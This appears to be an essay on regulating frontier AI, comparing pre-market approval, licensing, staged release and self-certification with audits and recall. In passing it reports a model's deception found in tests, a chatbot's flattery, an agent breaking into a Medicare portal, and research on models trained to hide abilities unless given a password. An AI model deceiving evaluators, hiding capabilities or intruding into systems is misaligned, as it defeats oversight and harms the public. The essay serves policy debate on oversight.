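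*Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds that faster technological progress can justify slower adoption when the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. In that case, a more capable AI system would do more damage if something went wrong, so a government that saw capabilities improving quickly would have more reason to wait for information. Firms that do not bear all the damage make poor decisions about adoption, and the paper finds that applying one rule to every sector helps but generally does not fully solve this problem.

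Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes instead that society learns about AI's harms by using it. Delay then postpones both the benefits and the discovery of the harms, which generally favours faster adoption, especially if it is reversible. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his argument, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real use.

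Each assumption fits some AI harms. OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra's deception in tests, but recognised GPT-4o's flattery as a problem only after release. Delaying release can also help if researchers use the time to develop better tests, but if nobody investigates anything during the delay, it only postpones the benefits.

Gans's argument is weakest when a single incident could cause permanent harm. A school can change its policy after discovering that chatbots have made pupils lazy, but a government can't undo the deaths from an outbreak by changing its policy on pathogens. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) accepts that AI's unintended consequences are likely to be difficult to reverse. He proposes more small-scale experiments to find harms while society can still limit them, which brings him closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's gradual adoption.

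### Limited release followed by a decision

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) turn the idea of small experiments into a rule. If the expected harm is small compared with the benefits, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise, it lets a limited number of people use the AI system, then either approves a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. They cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a developer voluntarily limiting access to learn about risks.

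The central assumption is that developers and regulators honestly disagree about the danger, and that regulators cannot observe what developers believe. In the worked example, a regulator who thinks that 5% of AI models are harmful would favour approval if K exceeded 1,315. By the same method, a developer who thinks that only 1% are harmful would favour it only if K exceeded 8,115. If both agree that K is 3,000, the regulator would still favour approval and the developer would not.

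Making the developer pay for any harm does not settle the disagreement, because an optimistic developer expects to pay very little. Taxing the expected harm in advance could work if the tax corrected for the developer's optimism, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to lower their tax. A limit on the number of users avoids this problem because the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. It also works when the damage would exceed what the developer could pay.

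The best size for the limited release depends on how quickly extra users reveal harm and how valuable the information is. In one version of their formula, a million users would certainly reveal the harm, and a smaller group's chance of revealing it would be the square root of its share of that million. The regulator divides the expected future benefit from better information by the expected net harm from each early user. Suppose this ratio is 0.01 and there are 100 million potential users. The best limit is (0.5 × 0.01 × 100)² × 1 million = 250,000 users, who would have a 50% chance of revealing the harm. If the ratio were half as large, the limit would fall to 62,500 users, with a 25% chance.

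Guerreiro and colleagues judge success by the regulator's beliefs, which assumes the regulator is right about the risk. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the same policy will delay or block useful systems. Regulators also have to revise their limits as they learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) supports limits that change with the regulator's beliefs, because these give the best guaranteed result when the regulator cannot predict what else the developer might discover.

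Guerreiro and colleagues find that limited release serves no purpose if it cannot be reversed, because the regulator has no later decision to make. The regulator should instead allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest. Open weights come close to this case, since even a small first release can spread to everyone.

Limited release may still help if the developer can withdraw the AI model but some of the damage is permanent. In a variant of the worked example, a tenth of users get access for three months, which is enough to reveal whether the model is harmful. A good model yields 3 during the trial and 210 afterwards. If irreversible harm is proportional to the number of users, a harmful model causes a loss of 30 + 0.1K. Limited release is then worth (0.95 × 213) − 0.05 × (30 + 0.1K), or 200.85 − 0.005K. This is better than approval for any K, and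 better than full release when K exceeds 270.

The advantage of limited release disappears if a single user can cause all the irreversible harm. Its value is then 200.85 − 0.05K, which is always lower than the value of releasing to everyone at once, because limited release delays the benefits without reducing the permanent damage. A trial with a tenth of users therefore suits risks that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice. If the risk is that the model helps someone make a biological weapon, the regulator has to choose the early users carefully as well as limit their number. A small group may also never encounter a rare harm.

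### Who should look for the harm?

Under any of these policies, someone has to look for harm, which takes resources away from other work. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, study a firm that can divide its resources between developing a product and investigating its risks. More investigation makes the firm less likely to develop the product successfully. They mention an OpenAI team working on long-term risks that was supposed to receive 20% of the company's computing power but had not received it when OpenAI disbanded the team.

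They conclude that either the firm or the regulator should do most of the investigating, depending on who can do it more easily. The firm should take the lead if diverting staff and computers would barely reduce its chance of success and the regulator would find the investigation difficult. If the reverse is true, the regulator should. Regulators should investigate hardest when a product's benefits are close to its expected harm, because new information is then most likely to change their decision.

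Theory does not clearly favour either approach for frontier AI. Developers have the expertise and computers to look for harms, but they are competing to release better models. Firms competing for a market each have less reason to divert resources to safety than a monopolist would have. Several firms may still find more harms together than one would alone, because any of them might discover a given harm.

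Rules that lead the regulator to make good decisions can remove the firm's reason to investigate its product. When the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows a product whose effects are unknown, so a firm that finds evidence of harm gains nothing and is fined. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product unless someone establishes how harmful it is. The firm could then investigate to avoid a ban, but in Figueroa and colleagues' theory, the fines needed to lead the regulator to good decisions would take all the firm's profits.

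To make the firm investigate, the government has to accept some worse decisions by the regulator. It can let the regulator ban a product without proof of harm even when the expected harm is small, which gives the firm a reason to produce evidence. When the expected harm is large, the government can limit the fines so that a firm can disclose its findings and still keep some of its profit.

Figueroa and colleagues assume that the regulator cannot investigate before the product enters the market, and that the product harms nobody during the investigation. Neither assumption fits frontier AI well. American officials already test some models before release, and a regulator may need a long time to investigate, as NHTSA did with Tesla's Autopilot, while people continue to get hurt. The theory leaves out harm during the investigation, which is one of the main reasons to require approval first, so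 it cannot settle whether regulators should require it.

The conflict over fines probably remains under either approach, because a developer that can only lose by finding a fault will not look very hard. Lower penalties for faults that developers find and report themselves would help. But the reduction would have to be smaller for developers that release a model despite suspecting a serious fault. Otherwise, they could skip testing and report the fault later for a lower penalty.

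## What has been proposed for frontier AI, and what do critics answer?

Most proposals for frontier AI mix approval with self-certification. They differ mainly in who would judge the danger, whether the judge would examine a model or its developer, and how early the examination would begin.

### Licences for training and release

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues described three ways to enforce safety standards. Developers could certify themselves voluntarily. A supervisory authority could investigate them, publicise their violations and fine them. Or the government could require a licence to release a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop one. The 24 authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, thought voluntary certification would probably not be enough.

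Proponents of acting early argue that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse, and models spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Fining a developer cannot retrieve leaked weights, but a development licence could require protection against theft before training begins. American law already has similar rules for experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before test flights, and for laboratories that handle certain dangerous pathogens.

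Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for activities that might cause large-scale harm, where other rules seem inadequate. They thought licensing could be excessive for the models of 2023.

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) shows how licences could also cover data centres. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre where OpenAI trains a model, and OpenAI would need one licence to train the model and another to release it. The regulator could then set security rules for the data centre as well as safety tests for the model.

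### An aircraft certificate for AI

*Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the process that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to approve new types of aircraft. A model would pass through these gates:

1. The developer reports how much computing it plans to use for training. Only models above 10²⁶ operations need to go further.
2. The developer submits the model's design, a training schedule, its safety and security measures, and predictions of what the model will be able to do at several points during training. If the regulator finds these convincing, it authorises training.
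3. During training, the developer tests saved copies of the model against its predictions. The regulator can pause training if the model's abilities grow much faster than expected. Meanwhile, the regulator lists the requirements for release and the developer plans how to prove that it meets each one.
4. After training, the developer carries out the tests. The regulator repeats a sample of them, preferably without revealing in advance which ones it has chosen.
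5. If the results are satisfactory, the regulator issues a "deployment card" that states where and how the developer may use the model. It continues to inspect the developer and can suspend or revoke the certificate.

This scheme would cover models that never go on sale, such as the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. It would also save time, because the regulator and developer would agree on the tests during the months of training.

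The third gate is the hardest to build. Aviation rules set exact requirements, such as that a two-engine airliner above 400 feet during take-off must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2%, but nobody knows which measurements would show that an AI model is safe. *Certified Safe* does not offer a list of requirements. It rates both writing one and proving compliance as "deep" challenges, which need much more research before approval could work.

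### Self-certification with audits and recall

Under a strong form of self-certification, a developer would test its model against a published standard and release it without asking permission. Outside auditors would check the developer's work, and the developer would have to report incidents. An authority could investigate, impose fines and order a recall, and victims could sue.

Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits rather than a regulator controlled by the White House. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is more sceptical of new rules and would normally use existing laws to govern what AI does in each industry.

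The main attraction of this approach is that users don't have to wait for tests that can't prove a model safe. Officials also learn from real harms. Farahany reports that the law professor Daniel Ho favours a system like the one for reporting drug side effects, because policymakers don't understand the technology well enough and would otherwise be guessing about theoretical dangers.

*Certified Safe* claims that any regulator with the power to order recalls also controls releases, and so is in effect an approval regulator. But NHTSA, the US car safety regulator, has had recall powers for decades, and carmakers still launch new models without consulting it. The claim better fits the events of June 2026, when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 soon after Anthropic's forced withdrawal. A recall power probably works like approval only when officials use it quickly and unpredictably.

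### A standards body funded by industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms fund and a federal agency supervises. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for deception and for dangerous hacking and biological abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first but later required to release a model in the United States, which would turn the scheme into pre-market approval.

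Such a body could pay higher salaries than a government department can and probably update its tests faster than Congress can amend a law. The private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would have similar advantages. However, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks and other issuers that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The article also warns that a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies.

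The proposal comes from three people, two of whom advised federal agencies on AI. Money from outside the industry would pay for defining what counts as "safe", while AI companies would fund shared testing tools. This would protect the standard itself, but developers could still pressure whoever applies it.

### Approving the developer's process

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. In June 2026, after the government had intervened over Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, Ball described the federal testing programme as involuntary licensing in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done*. According to SmarterX, he proposes instead that government-certified auditors check each developer against its own published safety framework.

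A stricter version would be process approval, in which a developer could not release any frontier model until an authority had approved its methods. Europe already requires this of carmakers that update their software. For AI, process approval would avoid arguments about whether an update creates a new model. It could also cover models that the developer uses only internally, and one examination could serve for many releases.

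A developer can follow its procedures and still release a dangerous model, especially if it wrote those procedures itself, as California allows. The government would therefore need to set minimum requirements for the framework and decide how much risk a developer may accept.

### Staged release

Anderljung and colleagues also proposed matching a model's release to its assessed risk. Their examples show how the restrictions would increase:

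| Assessed risk | Example | Release |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that summarises scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Limits on sharing the weights, and close monitoring for perhaps 12 months |
| Severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also predict how pathogens might evade them | Identity checks, limits on use and strict monitoring |
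| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably control | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release |

The second row describes a true staged release, because the developer could drop the restrictions if no clear evidence of severe risk appeared. Officials would learn from real use while the developer could still withdraw the model, and they would have a milder option than a complete shutdown. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) called for a middle course after Anthropic's two models had been unavailable for 18 days.

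However, a 12-month trial may be too long for the current market. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so a model could be obsolete before its trial ended. Shorter trials would suit the market better but reveal less about rare harms.

### Do the conditions for approval hold?

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing and an official's power to refuse approval. They studied why this works for medicines and identified conditions that an AI regulator would also need. The table applies their main conditions to frontier AI in 2026.

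| Condition | Does it hold? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | Partly | The weights are a fixed file, but tools and further training change what the model can do |
| Identifiable firms | Mostly | Few companies develop frontier models, though many others modify or deploy them |
| Tests that measure the risk | No | Tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it is absent |
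| Visible testing and development | Partly | Developers disclose more than they did, but still control most outsiders' access |
| Enforceable bans | Partly | Governments can stop hosted models within their reach, but not copies of open-weight ones |

Even identifying which models need approval is difficult, because thresholds based on training computation go out of date. *Certified Safe* notes that a model from late 2023 with 7 billion parameters outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion.

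Testing is the condition furthest from being met, and Carpenter and Ezell consider it perhaps the greatest obstacle. Drug regulators know that many medicines can damage the liver and have established ways to measure the damage, whereas AI testers have to imagine harms that have never occurred. Carpenter and Ezell compare this problem to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a steep enough fall in house prices.

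State reporting laws and embedded assessors now let outsiders see more of developers' testing than they could when Carpenter and Ezell wrote in 2024. METR, for example, has six people at Anthropic. But outsiders' access is still small compared with banking, where American regulators receive hundreds of figures from each bank every quarter and government agencies employ more than 60,000 examiners.

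Bans are easiest to enforce against American companies that host their own models, as the government showed in June, and much harder to enforce against foreign developers. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Even sceptical observers placed the model close to the best available. An American approval rule could keep Kimi K3 out of American companies' products, but could not stop people from downloading it elsewhere.

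Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval, because regulators can learn under lighter rules first. American drug law began in 1906 with powers to inspect medicines and remove them from sale. In 1937 a company sold a liquid antibiotic after checking its flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a toxic chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

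This history supports starting with self-certification, but the disaster Congress learned from ended once inspectors had collected the remaining bottles. Carpenter and Ezell warn that the worst AI harms might be hard to recover from, which could justify stricter rules from the start. Ball has the opposite worry, and told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that by acting early we might "lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic".

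### Would the regulator know enough?

Critics of approval doubt that officials could judge a frontier model competently. Smith, who supports considering licences, acknowledges that most machine learning experts work in industry and universities. Anderljung and colleagues warn that the industry can more easily capture a regulator that lacks expertise, so that it starts to serve the companies it oversees. Lorica sees a related problem with a proposal to check internal models before developers use them to build their successors, because someone has to set the criteria and decide when a model is safe enough.

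Supporters reply that a regulator would not need a huge staff, because only a few companies can afford to train frontier models. Smith suggests drawing on contractors and the Department of Energy's laboratories, which have powerful computers and experience with nuclear secrets. Regulators also need expertise under self-certification. NHTSA, for example, missed the General Motors ignition defect partly because its investigators did not understand how the air bags worked.

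A regulator can also delegate work to the maker's own employees, but the Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the aircraft. According to *Certified Safe*, Boeing persuaded the agency in 2014 to exempt the aircraft from one requirement and concealed what it knew about unsafe systems. Two of the aircraft later crashed, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal fraud charge.

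*Certified Safe* argues that the FAA's process works, citing a total of only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That count leaves out both 737 MAX crashes because they happened abroad. Aviation still has a very good safety record, but when a regulator delegates checks to the manufacturer, approval can become self-certification that the regulator merely signs. AI regulators would be strongly tempted to delegate, since developers have most of the experts and computers.

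### Who gains from licensing?

Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and tests over far more customers than small ones can. Smith warns that excessive rules could entrench a handful of powerful companies. According to Farahany, Ho similarly says that restricting open-weight models might help companies such as OpenAI that mostly sell access to closed ones.

The largest developers are also helping to shape the rules. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but urges the public not to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

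*Certified Safe* calls the burden on small firms a "shallow" problem, because its computing threshold would exempt nearly all of them. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for any that are not exempt. These measures would help start-ups that build products on existing models, but would do little for a new company trying to overtake the leaders, which would need approval just as it was running short of money.

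Regulators may also come to prefer a concentrated industry. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work better with few firms to watch. Officials who want an industry that is easy to supervise may therefore be reluctant to let in new competitors.

### Could officials punish disfavoured companies?

The Cato Institute fears that officials at an AI approval agency would use their power to block products to reward friends and hurt opponents, especially because people use AI to create speech that politicians may dislike. It also opposes the strict approval process used for drugs. Yet it considers the current federal arrangement for AI worse in some ways, because drug regulators must follow procedures set by law and tie their decisions to specific risks. In June the government accepted unwritten evidence against Anthropic's models, and the company had to negotiate privately to get them back.

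The Cato Institute therefore wants Congress to limit any federal controls to significant risks, with clear criteria and checks on officials. Gadinis would keep standards and audits independent of the White House. Neither remedy can guarantee fairness, because officials can apply even a clear rule selectively. But written reasons and a right of appeal would make favouritism easier to expose.

Recall powers can be abused in the same way. The government intervened against Anthropic after the company had released Fable 5, so a law that only abolished pre-market approval would not have prevented the intervention.

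### Delay and foreign rivals

Requiring approval delays the benefits of a good model, and the delay does more harm if foreign competitors don't have to wait. Smith warns that excessive rules could damage America's technological position. *Certified Safe* supports approval but rates this as a deep challenge. Kimi K3 makes the worry more concrete, because users waiting for an American model to be approved may be able to download a Chinese one.

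Hassabis's 30-day review would be a modest delay, but a review as long as the 18 months Dutch officials spent on Tesla's software could last longer than a model stays at the frontier. *Certified Safe* would shorten the wait by having regulators examine test results as they arrive. It also argues that approval could protect America's lead, because the developer would have to secure its model weights before training. A rival would gain far more from stealing a model than from having an extra month to catch up.

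Competition between countries does not always weaken regulation. Carpenter and Ezell point out that European drug rules used to be laxer than American ones, but Europe moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider its rules stricter. This example is hopeful, but the parallel with AI is not close, because a dangerous drug mainly harms patients in the country that approves it, while a dangerous AI model released in one country can harm people everywhere.

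### Does licensing restrict speech?

In the United States, a licensing law might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, says language models have a strong claim to be "pure speech". If courts agreed, the government would have to show that its restrictions were narrowly designed to serve a compelling purpose.

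Opponents of licensing can point to an earlier dispute over encryption. Lawfare recounts that the State Department refused to let a doctoral student, Daniel Bernstein, share an encryption program and a paper describing it. He sued, and a federal district court ruled that both were speech and that the export rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The Commerce Department's controls on Anthropic's models were also export restrictions.

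But Bernstein's case concerned source code, which programmers can read in a way that nobody can read a model's weights. A model's outputs may not be anybody's speech either. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of ChatGPT naming the best Beatle, an opinion that the user and everyone at OpenAI might reject. Salib, a legal scholar, argues that AI outputs, like loudspeakers, get some protection, but less than human speech.

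Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the First Amendment status of weights unsettled and recommends building speech protections into any licensing law anyway. Sensible protections would include deadlines for decisions and quick access to a court. The First Amendment objection is stronger against approval than against recall, because American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before speaking. It is also strongest for open weights, where approval would otherwise be most useful.

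### Would developers hide defects?

Self-certification depends on companies being honest, and several carmakers have been dishonest. There are already signs of incomplete reporting in AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, which distributes software for programmers. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the European AI Office about the Medicare breach. The institute thinks uncertainty about what the law requires may partly explain this, so it does not prove that OpenAI was concealing anything.

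Supporters of self-certification rely on audits to find what companies leave out, and whistleblowers can help too. *Certified Safe* recounts that a Volkswagen employee defied instructions in August 2015 and told regulators about the defeat devices, shortly before the company confessed. The paper recommends legal protection for employees who report misconduct, and possibly rewards like those of the American securities regulator, which paid whistleblowers over $500 million in 2021.

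Approval can also fail when a company lies. Researchers have trained models to hide their abilities unless the user enters a password, so a developer could show officials a model that seemed harmless. But an approval system also gives developers an extra reason to be honest. A developer will soon need permission for its next model, and a regulator that has caught it cheating can take longer to review that model. This pressure helped force Volkswagen to confess, and it could be stronger in AI because models become outdated quickly.

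### Can liability cover a catastrophe?

A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, but no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Smith reports that supporters of licensing think liability and other rules that apply only after harm are poorly suited to the most severe risks.

Carpenter and Ezell note that some libertarian writers would rely on liability and self-regulation. They reply that a society can use both approval and lawsuits, as already happens with medicines. Courts could compensate someone harmed by a chatbot's bad medical advice, while a separate rule dealt with pathogens. Self-certification could also include emergency powers to halt a release, as the FRONTIER Act does, but these would work only if somebody recognised the danger in time.

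### Does competition reward early release?

A company that releases first may win customers and investors, while the public bears much of the risk. *Certified Safe* argues that this leads developers to skimp on safety, and Anderljung and colleagues also doubt that self-regulation will be enough. Even a careful developer may fear that if it waits, it will lose the market to a less careful one.

Defenders of self-certification can answer that a reputation for safety is also valuable. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports this argument, although waiting was easier because the company was already selling GPT-6 Astra.

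A binding standard would reduce the pressure, because every company would have to pay to meet it. Audits and fines could enforce such a standard without approval before release, but only if they made it unprofitable to violate the standard in order to release first. If a month's lead were worth $1 billion to a developer, a $1 million fine would hardly affect its decision, whereas refusing approval would take away the lead.
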